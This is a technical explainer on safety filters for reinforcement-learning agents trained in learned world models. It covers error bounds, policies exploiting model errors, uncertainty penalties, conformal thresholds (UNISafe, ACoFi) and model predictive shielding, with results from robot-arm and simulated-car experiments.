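Rare failures are the other reason to take the horizon bound seriously. Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state systems to prove that their bound is tight. In one, the agent stays in the good state forever, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. A safety problem can have the same structure. Suppose a road has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of ice that makes a crash inevitable, and the model leaves out the ice. The model is off by only 0.001 per step and predicts no crashes, but 4.9 percent of real 50-step episodes end in one. The error may not show up in the data, because there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 recorded steps contain no ice, and a 5 percent chance that 3,000 steps contain none.

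Jiang notes that error growing in proportion to the horizon is the best one can hope for in general, with or without a learned model, and that many model-free methods do no better. Jiang suspects that models have a bad reputation because of the kind of error they make in a single step. A network trained to minimize its average prediction error can still predict states that could never occur, such as an impossible arrangement of pixels, and later predictions then build on those states.

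### Why training finds the model's mistakes

The horizon bound compares a policy's results in the model with the same policy's results in reality. But training selects the policy by how well it does in the model, which favours policies whose results the model overestimates.

The effect appears even with unbiased estimates. If ten equally good actions are each scored with an independent, normally distributed error, some scores will be too high and others too low, but the highest will usually be too high. On average it exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for two actions and 0.85 for three. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures.

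The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error is zero on average, the chosen option's average error is zero or positive.

Errors in the critic can make a safety filter treat a doomed state as recoverable. Suppose that each of ten actions would end 1 metre beyond the wall, and that the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 metres. The highest of the ten estimated margins would then average about +0.08 metres. The safety Bellman equation takes such a maximum at every update and passes the inflated value on to the states that lead there.

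The curse is weaker when one action is clearly better than the rest, because the errors then rarely change the choice. It is also weaker when the errors are positively correlated. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, it overestimates every braking action similarly, so their ranking may still be correct. But the filter intervenes too late even then, because it has to check whether the best action is good enough, and the model overestimates that action too.

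Timor and colleagues show that reward noise that averages zero leaves the updates of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for training policies, correct on average. The bias comes from repeatedly selecting what looks best. A policy that trains for a long time in one fixed model effectively compares far more than ten options, and can also learn to seek out states where the model is wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, saw a policy whose only task was to survive exploit errors in its world model. In a scenario from the video game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The researchers trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained the policy entirely inside it. In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. It could also move so that a fireball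 vanished as it began to form, and neither trick works in the real game.

They then varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are, and compared average survival in the model with average survival in the real game. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and a random policy survives 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
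|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Choosing among these policies by their results in the model would have selected the one that did worst in the real environment. Exploitation of the model's errors explains only part of the gap between imagined and real results. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the policy had nothing to exploit or learn. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

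Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that their policy could exploit the model so efficiently because it could access the model's internal memory as well as its predicted images. A backup policy that works on latent states has similar access. Recent papers on robot arms report the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes long imagined episodes that end in false successes, which train the policy towards outcomes that would not happen. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that wrong predictions distort the rewards and make training unstable. Both papers train task policies, and the equivalent of a false success for a backup policy would be an imagined rescue that would fail in reality.

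A task policy trained in the same model adds to the danger. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the task policy learns to favour fast approaches, and a filter trained in that model judges them safe. The task policy then steers the car towards the states that the filter misjudges. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of common-mode failure as a risk of systems whose parts share data and representations.

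### Imagined escapes from real failures

A world model that works on images can wrongly predict that a danger disappears, an error that would be obvious in a model of distance and speed. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must avoid two forbidden regions. The training data contained no recordings of the car entering one of them. When the researchers had the model predict such a drive, the imagined car jumped out of the region to a safe place.

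The safety critic learns from this jump as if it were real. The state after the jump has a good margin, so the safety Bellman equation gives a good value to the states before it. If the failure classifier also does not flag the unfamiliar region, the critic classes the path into it as safe. The backup policy could then learn to drive there, because in the model the region is a way out of danger.

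Dyna-SAuR guards against bad predictions by treating them as unreliable when its networks disagree. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement reveals such errors in recurrent state-space models, the type of world model used by the popular Dreamer family of agents. They trained five agents on each of four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each agent, five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement was used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

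The researchers started imagined episodes from familiar states, where disagreement was lowest, and unfamiliar states, where it was highest. After each of 50 steps, they compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's positions after the same actions. The position error grew in both groups, but disagreement stayed low throughout the episodes that started from familiar states. In the episodes that started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high, then quickly fell to the same low level while the predictions were still wrong.

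Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to drift towards familiar states. Within a few steps, the model turns an unusual body position into one that is common in the training data. The five networks have plenty of data on such positions, so they agree on what happens next. Each may be right about how a normal stride continues, but the real body is no longer in a normal stride. Low disagreement shows only that the next step is predictable from the imagined state, even if that state already differs from the real one.

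For a car, the equivalent would be an imagined skid that turns into ordinary straight driving. The networks might disagree during the first steps of the skid, so a filter that checks every step could catch it. The filter is much less likely to catch the error in the episodes from familiar starts, where it builds up without any rise in disagreement.

The pull also made reward predictions too optimistic. Over 5,000 imagined episodes per task and type of model, they were systematically higher than the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when the model received a new observation at every step. A likely reason is that a trained agent's data consist largely of successful behaviour, so predictions that drift towards familiar data also drift towards success.

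It is uncertain how far this carries over to safety, because Berger and colleagues measured rewards, not failures. If most recordings show upright walking, the model could turn an imagined stumble into walking, and the backup policy would learn that it had recovered. If the dataset is full of falls, the bias might be toward falling instead. The evidence for the pull comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which the researchers describe as observations rather than definitive findings. However, they directly measured that the error grew without a matching rise in disagreement.

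The problem may be smaller for models of measured states, such as the seven networks in Dyna-SAuR. In a comparison on a similar running task, predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and disagreement between predictions rose with the error. But the networks' predictions can still all be wrong in the same way, because the networks learn from the same recordings. If the road was dry in every recording, they may all predict dry-road braking on a wet road. Seo and colleagues likewise warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar.

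### How quickly a filter's benefit shrinks

The braking example shows the direction of the damage, but says little about its size in a realistic task. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured this for simulated robot arms. The task policies were vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bolla did not train a backup policy. The filter looks ahead with a model and chooses among ready-made movements:

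1. The task policy proposes ten actions, which take half a second.
2. The filter simulates them from a copy of the current state. If it finds no violation, the robot carries out the first five and the cycle starts again.
3. Otherwise, the filter simulates 15 other proposals from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all 16 proposals are unsafe, it also simulates two hand-written fallback motions. One lifts the gripper, and the other lifts it away from the nearest object that is not part of the task.

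A violation means pushing the wrong object by more than 5 millimetres, pressing too hard, tilting a carried object too far or hitting the robot's own arm.

Bolla first used the simulator itself as the model, so the predictions were exact. The share of episodes without a violation rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The 30.8-point gain came from a set of three household tasks, one of which contributed most of it. Outside that set, the largest gain was 25.7 points.

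For one of the policies, Bolla then moved the objects in the filter's copy, except any the robot was touching, by small random distances before each decision. The table shows the results for two sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Errors are median distances from the true position.

| Result | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe episodes with exact positions | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
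| Share of the gain lost at an error of 3.18 mm | 70% | 34% |
| Share lost through wrong predictions alone | 39% | 21% |

The last two rows differ because the filter also uses the positions to check how far an object has already moved. A large error can make an object appear to have moved past the 5-millimetre limit, so the filter cannot flag a new violation. On LIBERO-10, the uncertainty range with error overlaps the range without it, so the size of that loss is unclear.

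As position error grew, the filter became unreliable at choosing safe actions long before it became unreliable at detecting danger. In recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial with an error of 2.35 millimetres, it still scored 0.95 at telling dangerous proposals from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when the proposed movement was dangerous and a safe alternative existed, it picked a safe one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with exact positions and 28 percent for random choice. Choosing an escape is more sensitive to error because it requires comparing actions whose outcomes may differ by millimetres, whereas detecting danger requires only a rough idea of the situation.

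Errors in physics can do more harm than errors in position. On LIBERO-10, correct choices fell to 69 percent when friction was set 10 percent too low and to 64 percent when it was set 10 percent too high. With a position error of 9.42 millimetres, 82 percent of choices were correct. The friction test is the closest in the study to a learned model that simulates braking incorrectly, but it used recorded decisions and did not measure how many more episodes would have become unsafe.

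A model's average error can also be small even when some of its errors are large enough to matter. Bolla trained a network to read object positions from camera images. For objects that were not part of the task, its median error was only 0.56 millimetres, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 millimetres. Errors were larger for the objects the robot had to handle. The filter's gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with these readings than with random errors of about the same median. At a quarter of all decisions, the readings made at least one limit appear already broken, which disabled the filter for that limit.

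Learned models ranked actions poorly even with good inputs. Bolla trained six safety critics on simulated outcomes from 46,202 decisions. Five received the proposed movement as an input and scored between 0.78 and 0.86 at detecting danger. The sixth received only the current state and matched the best of the five. The critics had evidently learned to recognize dangerous situations but had learned little about which actions were dangerous. When ranking the 16 proposals at a single decision, the first five scored about 0.55 to 0.56, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that only 1,641 of the training decisions offered both safe and unsafe proposals.

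Models that predict the future explicitly were no better. A learned dynamics model scored 0.57 at the same kind of ranking, and a latent world model scored about 0.45. A video model's predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 millimetres, while assuming that the objects would not move gave an error of 5.8 millimetres. These results apply only to the models and data that Bolla tried, and data with more decisions that involve a real choice might improve the ranking.

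A backup policy trained in a flawed model could do better than this filter because it can react to new observations at every step, whereas the filter commits to five actions at a time. It could also do worse, because long training gives it many more chances to find a movement that the model overrates, while the filter compares at most 18 movements.

Using only the fallback motions may make the filter less dependent on fine comparisons. With exact predictions, Bolla dropped the ranking and tried only the two fallbacks whenever the proposed movement was unsafe. Safety came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, though the robot completed somewhat fewer tasks on LIBERO-10. Lifting the gripper gets the arm out of many kinds of trouble, so the filter mainly has to recognise that the proposed movement is worse than the fallback. Bolla did not test this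 simpler filter with position errors, and even this comparison required an exact simulation of both movements.

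## How can training and deployment allow for model error?

Designers can allow for model error during training by restricting or penalising the predictions that the backup policy learns from. At run time, they can compare predictions with what happens and make the safety filter intervene earlier if the model has been wrong. The training methods are older, and most of them estimate the model's error from how much several networks disagree, so they fail when all the networks are wrong in the same way.

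### Short rollouts from real states

Model errors build up along a rollout, so the simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which picks a state from the log of real transitions, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps and trains on the result. MBPO therefore uses many short rollouts from real states instead of a few long ones from the start of the task.

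To choose $k$, they derived a lower bound on the real return $J$, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J \;\ge\; J_{\text{branch}} - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return estimated with the branches, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The number $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error per step in the states that the new policy visits. Longer branches give more information about the new policy, so the first two terms shrink as $k$ increases, while the last one grows.

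After $k$ steps, one more is worthwhile when $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy change of 0.1, the best number of steps is 69 for a model error of 0.05, 11 for an error of 0.09, and 0 for an error of 0.1 or more. A more pessimistic version of the bound assumes that the error grows by twice the policy change, which makes $k = 0$, or not using the model, always the best choice. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grows when the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly the more data the model has.

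Short branches stop the imagined car from drifting far from any real situation, but they don't correct a systematic error. If the model overestimates the braking force, the mistake is present in every step. The safety critic links these steps through its updates, so it learns the same wrong stopping distance whether the branches last one step or fifty.

Short branches also limit how close a backup policy's training gets to failure. If every logged state is at least 15 metres from the wall and the speed is 10 m/s, a five-step branch lasting half a second ends at least 10 metres away, so the training data contain no crashes.

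### Stopping when uncertainty has built up

A fixed rollout length is crude because the model may be reliable for 80 steps from one state and for three from another. Infoprop, which Dyna-SAuR uses, sets the length while the rollout is running. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to fix a problem with the usual way of sampling from several networks. Picking one network at random at every step adds the networks' disagreement to the rollout as if it were randomness in the environment.

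Suppose gusts move a vehicle by a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$ metres per step, and the networks' average predictions differ by a standard deviation of $d = 0.4$ metres. The usual method spreads the imagined positions by 0.5 metres per step, and by 2.5 metres after 25 steps, when the real spread is 1.5 metres. Infoprop instead treats the sampled prediction $\hat{s}$ as a noisy measurement of the true next state. In one dimension, its next state is

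$$\tilde{s} = \mu + K(\hat{s}-\mu) + \sqrt{1-K}\;\sigma\,\xi, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' combined prediction and $\xi$ is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the example $K$ is 0.36, so Infoprop keeps about a third of the sample's deviation from $\mu$ and adds new noise of 0.24 metres. The total spread is again 0.3 metres, as it should be. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) illustrates the effect with a random walk, where ordinary rollouts spread too widely and Infoprop rollouts stay close to the real process.

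The entropy of the noise that Infoprop adds also measures how much information the disagreement destroyed. Dyna-SAuR compares this entropy, $H$, with two thresholds, which Frauenknecht and colleagues set from the model's predictions on real data. A rollout stops if a single step has a higher entropy than 99 percent of those predictions, or if the entropy summed over its steps exceeds 100 times that of a very precise prediction, one at the lowest percentile.

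After 120,000 real steps on a simulated one-legged hopper, MBPO's 11-step rollouts already spread widely. MACURA, an earlier method that adapts rollout length up to a limit of 10 steps, produced better data than MBPO. Infoprop rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and still resembled the real data. The resulting agent matched or beat MACURA on several standard locomotion tasks.

On a simulated humanoid, however, training became unstable even though the imagined data stayed accurate. The researchers suspect the critic overfitted. On the hopper, a strict threshold gave the best data but made learning unstable, and a looser one made learning steadier. A designer therefore can't choose the threshold by data quality alone.

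Infoprop's formulas also assume that the networks' combined prediction is correct on average wherever the model counts as accurate. When all the networks are wrong in the same way, as on a wet road after training on dry roads, $d$ is close to zero and the rollout continues.

### Penalising uncertain transitions

Stopping a rollout keeps doubtful predictions out of the training data but gives the policy no reason to avoid the situations that produce them. A penalty does. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies from fixed datasets, where no new experience can correct the model, and subtracted a penalty from each imagined reward:

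$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error. If it is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the real return. The argument goes as follows:

1. The return in the model differs from the real return because each predicted next state may be worth more or less than the real one.
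2. This difference in value is at most the model's error in that step, multiplied by a constant $c$ that depends on how widely values can vary.
3. Subtracting $\gamma c\,u(s,a)$ at each step therefore removes at least as much as the model could have overestimated.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99. A total variation error of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

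The same argument gives a smaller $c$ for a policy that only has to avoid failure. If its only reward is −1 for a failure, values stay between −1 and 0, so $c$ is 1. The real probability of failure is then at most the imagined probability plus the sum of the model's errors along the way. This matches the horizon bound, but the sum is now part of the training objective, so training favors escapes that the model predicts well.

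All of this depends on $u$ being at least as large as the real error, which nobody can check without knowing the real dynamics. Yu and colleagues used the variance the model predicts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this kind usually measure the disagreement between networks. Either estimate can be smaller than the true error.

Reward can also outweigh a penalty. A task policy will still take a shortcut across an unfamiliar patch of road if it earns 20 points for doing so and loses only 5 in penalties. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage over MOReL, a method from the same year that ends the episode when uncertainty passes a threshold, because the policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. Allowing those steps is reasonable for a policy trained to earn reward, but it is a poor rule when a single bad step can wreck the machine. The next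 section covers SOOPER, a method with formal guarantees that also uses an uncertainty penalty.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues take the stricter approach for backup policies that work on camera images. Their method, UNISafe, puts unfamiliar transitions into the failure set, as Dyna-SAuR does with its certain set for measured states. UNISafe adds an uncertainty score, a threshold and a new margin function to the basic latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues.

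The score comes from five or ten small networks trained alongside a finished world model. Given the latent state and the action, each predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state. The score is the entropy of the $K$ distributions mixed together, minus their average entropy:

$$u = H_2\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

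This quantity, a Jensen-Rényi divergence, is zero if all the distributions are identical, however wide they are. Suppose two networks predict positions a metre apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the distributions overlap heavily and the score is 0.12. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the distributions barely overlap and the score is 0.69, almost the maximum for two networks. The variance between the two predicted positions is the same in both cases.

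The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits from held-out data without assuming a particular distribution. For the simulated block task described below, it worked like this:

1. Set aside 100 recordings that the model was not trained on.
2. In each recording, find the score that 95 percent of the transitions stay below.
3. Sort these 100 values and take the 96th smallest as the threshold $\epsilon$.

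There is then at least a 95 percent chance that 95 percent or more of the transitions in a new recording from the same source will stay below $\epsilon$. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed alarms, because the held-out recordings contain no unfamiliar transitions to test against.

UNISafe then replaces the classifier's margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\,\}$$

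where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the transition into it was too uncertain. This takes care of the imagined car that jumped out of a forbidden region to safety. If the networks disagree about the jump, the margin is negative at that point, and a safe landing can't make up for it. The backup policy therefore learns to stay out of regions where such jumps occur.

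At run time, the filter switches to the backup policy if the proposed action is too uncertain or leads to a state with a low safety value. If the backup policy's action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person, which works better for a robot arm at a table than for a car on a motorway.

### UNISafe in simulation and on a Jenga tower

In a simulated driving test, UNISafe was trained on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. It still recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. These results depend heavily on how the threshold is calibrated, since raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43 percent.

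The test also showed why the score has to depend on the action. A score that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar recognised 56 percent of the unsafe states. The model's predictions drift towards familiar states, so unsafe states often can't be recognised from the predicted state alone.

Another driving test had a round obstacle, and its data combined 1,000 expert drives, which never entered a doomed state, with a varying number of random drives, some of which did. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states classified correctly:

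| Random drives in the data | Basic latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The advantage disappears once the data cover failures well. With 50 random drives, the backup policy stayed safe in 82 percent of runs from 181 difficult starts, compared with 63 percent for the basic filter. The two performed about equally over all recoverable starts.

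In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions and also tried two other uncertainty scores:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Basic latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
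| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted randomness | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the basic filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. The score based on plain variance prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of attempts unfinished, probably because it also rises with ordinary randomness. With a different task policy, UNISafe reduced failures from 44 to 15 percent but left 28 percent of attempts unfinished.

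The researchers also tested whether a soft penalty was enough. They trained a task policy with LOMPO, a MOPO-like method for camera images, using the same uncertainty score as a penalty. It failed in 63 percent of attempts, and in 95 percent of attempts at a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter lowered the failure rates to 26 and 36 percent, although 33 and 23 percent of attempts then remained unfinished. This is evidence against relying on a penalty in the task policy. It is weaker evidence against using one in a backup policy, because LOMPO's policy was also trained to maximize reward, and the researchers report only one penalty weight.

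The hardware test used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. The data contained 480 successful recordings, 90 in which the tower fell, and 150 of random movement without contact. The researchers switched on a filter and replayed the commands from 50 runs that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 percent of replays with UNISafe and 82 percent with the basic filter, even though the basic filter had a stricter safety threshold to make the comparison fairer.

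Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation.

### Adjusting the threshold at run time

Before deployment, UNISafe fixes which situations count as unfamiliar. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) argue in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that this can keep a robot out of new but harmless regions. Their method, ACoFi, trains an ordinary latent safety filter and adjusts its switching threshold while the robot operates.

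After each step, ACoFi checks whether the critic was too optimistic. It compares the value $Q(z_t,a_t)$ that the critic gave the action with a target $R_t$, which it computes from the discounted safety Bellman equation once the next observation has arrived:

$$S_t = \max\{\,0,\ Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t\,\}$$

The filter then adds a safety allowance $q_t$ to its threshold, so that a proposed action needs a higher value to pass. The allowance is a quantile of the past scores. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.2, for example, it is the score that 80 percent of past errors did not exceed. A rule called adaptive conformal inference keeps moving this level:

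$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the user accepts, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With the values used in the driving test, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger allowance. The changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss, whatever distribution the errors come from. If misses accumulate, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

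With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from 0.2 by at most $17/T$. It is at most about 22 percent after 1,000 steps but could be as high as 37 percent after 100. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the critic's estimate falls short by more than the allowance, but even a single miss can be serious.

In tests on a simulated car with randomly disturbed speed or steering, ACoFi averaged 1.7 to 2.4 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps, compared with 3.4 to 4.8 for a fixed threshold. ACoFi used the backup policy somewhat more often, but all its runs still reached their goals.

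In a harder navigation task, unsafe steps fell from 140 in 1,000 to between 20 and 54, depending on $\alpha$. With either kind of threshold, the filtered cars reached only about one goal per run, while the unfiltered car reached almost six.

In both tests, the researchers used the learned critic to determine which steps counted as unsafe, and they did not report collisions with the obstacles. The results therefore show that ACoFi keeps the critic's estimates higher, but whether it prevents accidents depends on the critic being roughly right.

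### Checking predictions against observations

Cao and Bansal argue that both kinds of signal can fail to detect that a model is wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The basic latent filter, UNISafe, and ACoFi all let the car hit an obstacle.

UNISafe's score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and a map of the scores showed no visible difference between the inside and the outside. This happened because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. Its critic had learned from the wrong model and estimated that the situation was improving. ACoFi compares two estimates from this critic, and they can agree even when both are wrong.

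Their remedy uses a simpler signal. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat{z}_t$, and shortly afterwards the encoder infers the actual one, $z_t$, with the help of the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat{z}_t\|_2$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius $q$, using the same update rule as ACoFi. The filter then assumes the worst within that radius of the next prediction:

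$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{z}\ V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-\hat{z}_{t+1}\|_2 \le \min(q,\ q_{\max})$$

Suppose the model predicts that the test car will be 10.3 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the margin is +0.3 metres. If recent predictions of its position were off by up to half a metre, the car could be as close as 9.8 metres, a margin of −0.2 metres, so the filter brakes. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the car may continue.

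The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to no possible scene. Cao and Bansal set the cap from held-out recordings, much as UNISafe sets its threshold. The filter starts with the full radius because it has no recent errors to use, then relaxes as data come in. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

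The paper proves a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm described below, that limit is 30 percent of the steps in the long run, with a probability of 95 percent. The proof assumes that the new run resembles the held-out recordings, which may not hold once the filter intervenes, since those recordings may not contain any recovery manoeuvres.

### A vase and a tomato

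Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the model's natural errors, their method had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. They also created mismatches by changing the time step that the model assumed or by feeding it camera images that were up to four steps old. With these mismatches, their method completed the most attempts and had far fewer failures than the basic filter and ACoFi.

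UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these shifts, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, repeatedly handed control to the backup policy, and left the robot stalled. The new method also left more attempts unfinished than before, which Cao and Bansal defend by arguing that an unfinished attempt, unlike a failure, is reversible. By the same argument, UNISafe is the better choice when a failure would be much worse than a stall.

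On hardware, a real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions under four filters, 480 runs in total:

| Condition | Failed recordings rescued |
|---|---|
| As in training | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | UNISafe and the new method rescued many, the other two very few |
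| Camera images ten steps old | The new method rescued the most, and the next best rescued half as many |

The jerk was an unusual action, so UNISafe's networks disagreed about it. The old images looked normal, and the networks agreed on predictions that no longer matched the robot's movements. With 20 failed recordings per condition, the exact proportions are uncertain, but the pattern fits the case of the slippery car. Replays also can't show stalling, because the recorded commands continue whatever the filter does.

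Searching for the worst case raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step. This fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second, but a faster robot might not have that long.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. Suppose again that the model overestimates the test car's brakes. While the car coasts towards the wall, every prediction is correct, so the radius shrinks. The first error appears when the filter brakes, and by then the car is too close to stop. Earlier braking on the same road would have exposed the error, but this would have helped only if the error was still recent enough to keep the radius large.

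Even then, the correction changes only when the backup policy takes over, not what it does. If the policy learned in an inaccurate model to brake where it should have swerved, an earlier switch gives it more room to brake but doesn't make it swerve. UNISafe changes the backup policy itself by training it to avoid transitions on which the networks' predictions disagree. The two methods therefore address different errors, and a designer could use both, but the experiments compared them only as alternatives.

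## What can be guaranteed when the model is learned?

The corrections in the previous section reduce failures but do not guarantee safety. Theorems that guarantee safety assume something about the dynamics, the backup policy or both. If the dynamics are known exactly, even a badly trained backup policy causes no failures. If the model is learned, most guarantees require someone to supply a backup policy that is already safe.

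### Learned backups in an exact simulator

Model predictive shielding tests the backup policy in simulation before it allows an action. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed it for systems with known dynamics and no randomness. The method needs an invariant set, a set of safe states that the backup policy never leaves once it is inside, such as standstill in front of the wall. At every step, the filter does the following:

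1. It simulates the action that the task policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated system reaches the invariant set without entering the failure set, the action goes through. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The proof is a short induction. The agent starts in the invariant set, so the backup policy can keep it safe from there. Suppose the backup policy can keep the agent safe from the current state. If the check succeeds, the simulation has shown that the backup policy can also keep it safe from the next state. If the check fails, the backup policy acts, and the agent moves one step along a route already known to be safe. The backup policy can therefore keep the agent safe from every state the agent reaches.

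This argument holds even if the backup policy is poor outside the invariant set. Bastani combines a simple controller that keeps the system inside the set with a recovery policy that brings it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the task policy has reached, with a reward for reaching the invariant set. If it is poorly trained, more checks fail and the task policy acts less often, but the agent stays safe.

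Bastani tested this on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The policies were trained on 200-step runs and tested on 1,000-step runs. Almost none of the states the task policy visited were safe without the filter, but all of them were with it. Without the recovery policy, the cart was just as safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the invariant set.

A backup policy that only heads for the invariant set can hinder the task, for example by stopping in front of an obstacle that the agent could drive around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that looks for a recovery route with higher reward. The original backup policy must be able to recover from every state on that route, so the guarantee still holds. On 13 benchmarks, the filter intervened 76 percent less often than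 in the original method, and returns were 29 percent higher. The planner also needs the exact dynamics.

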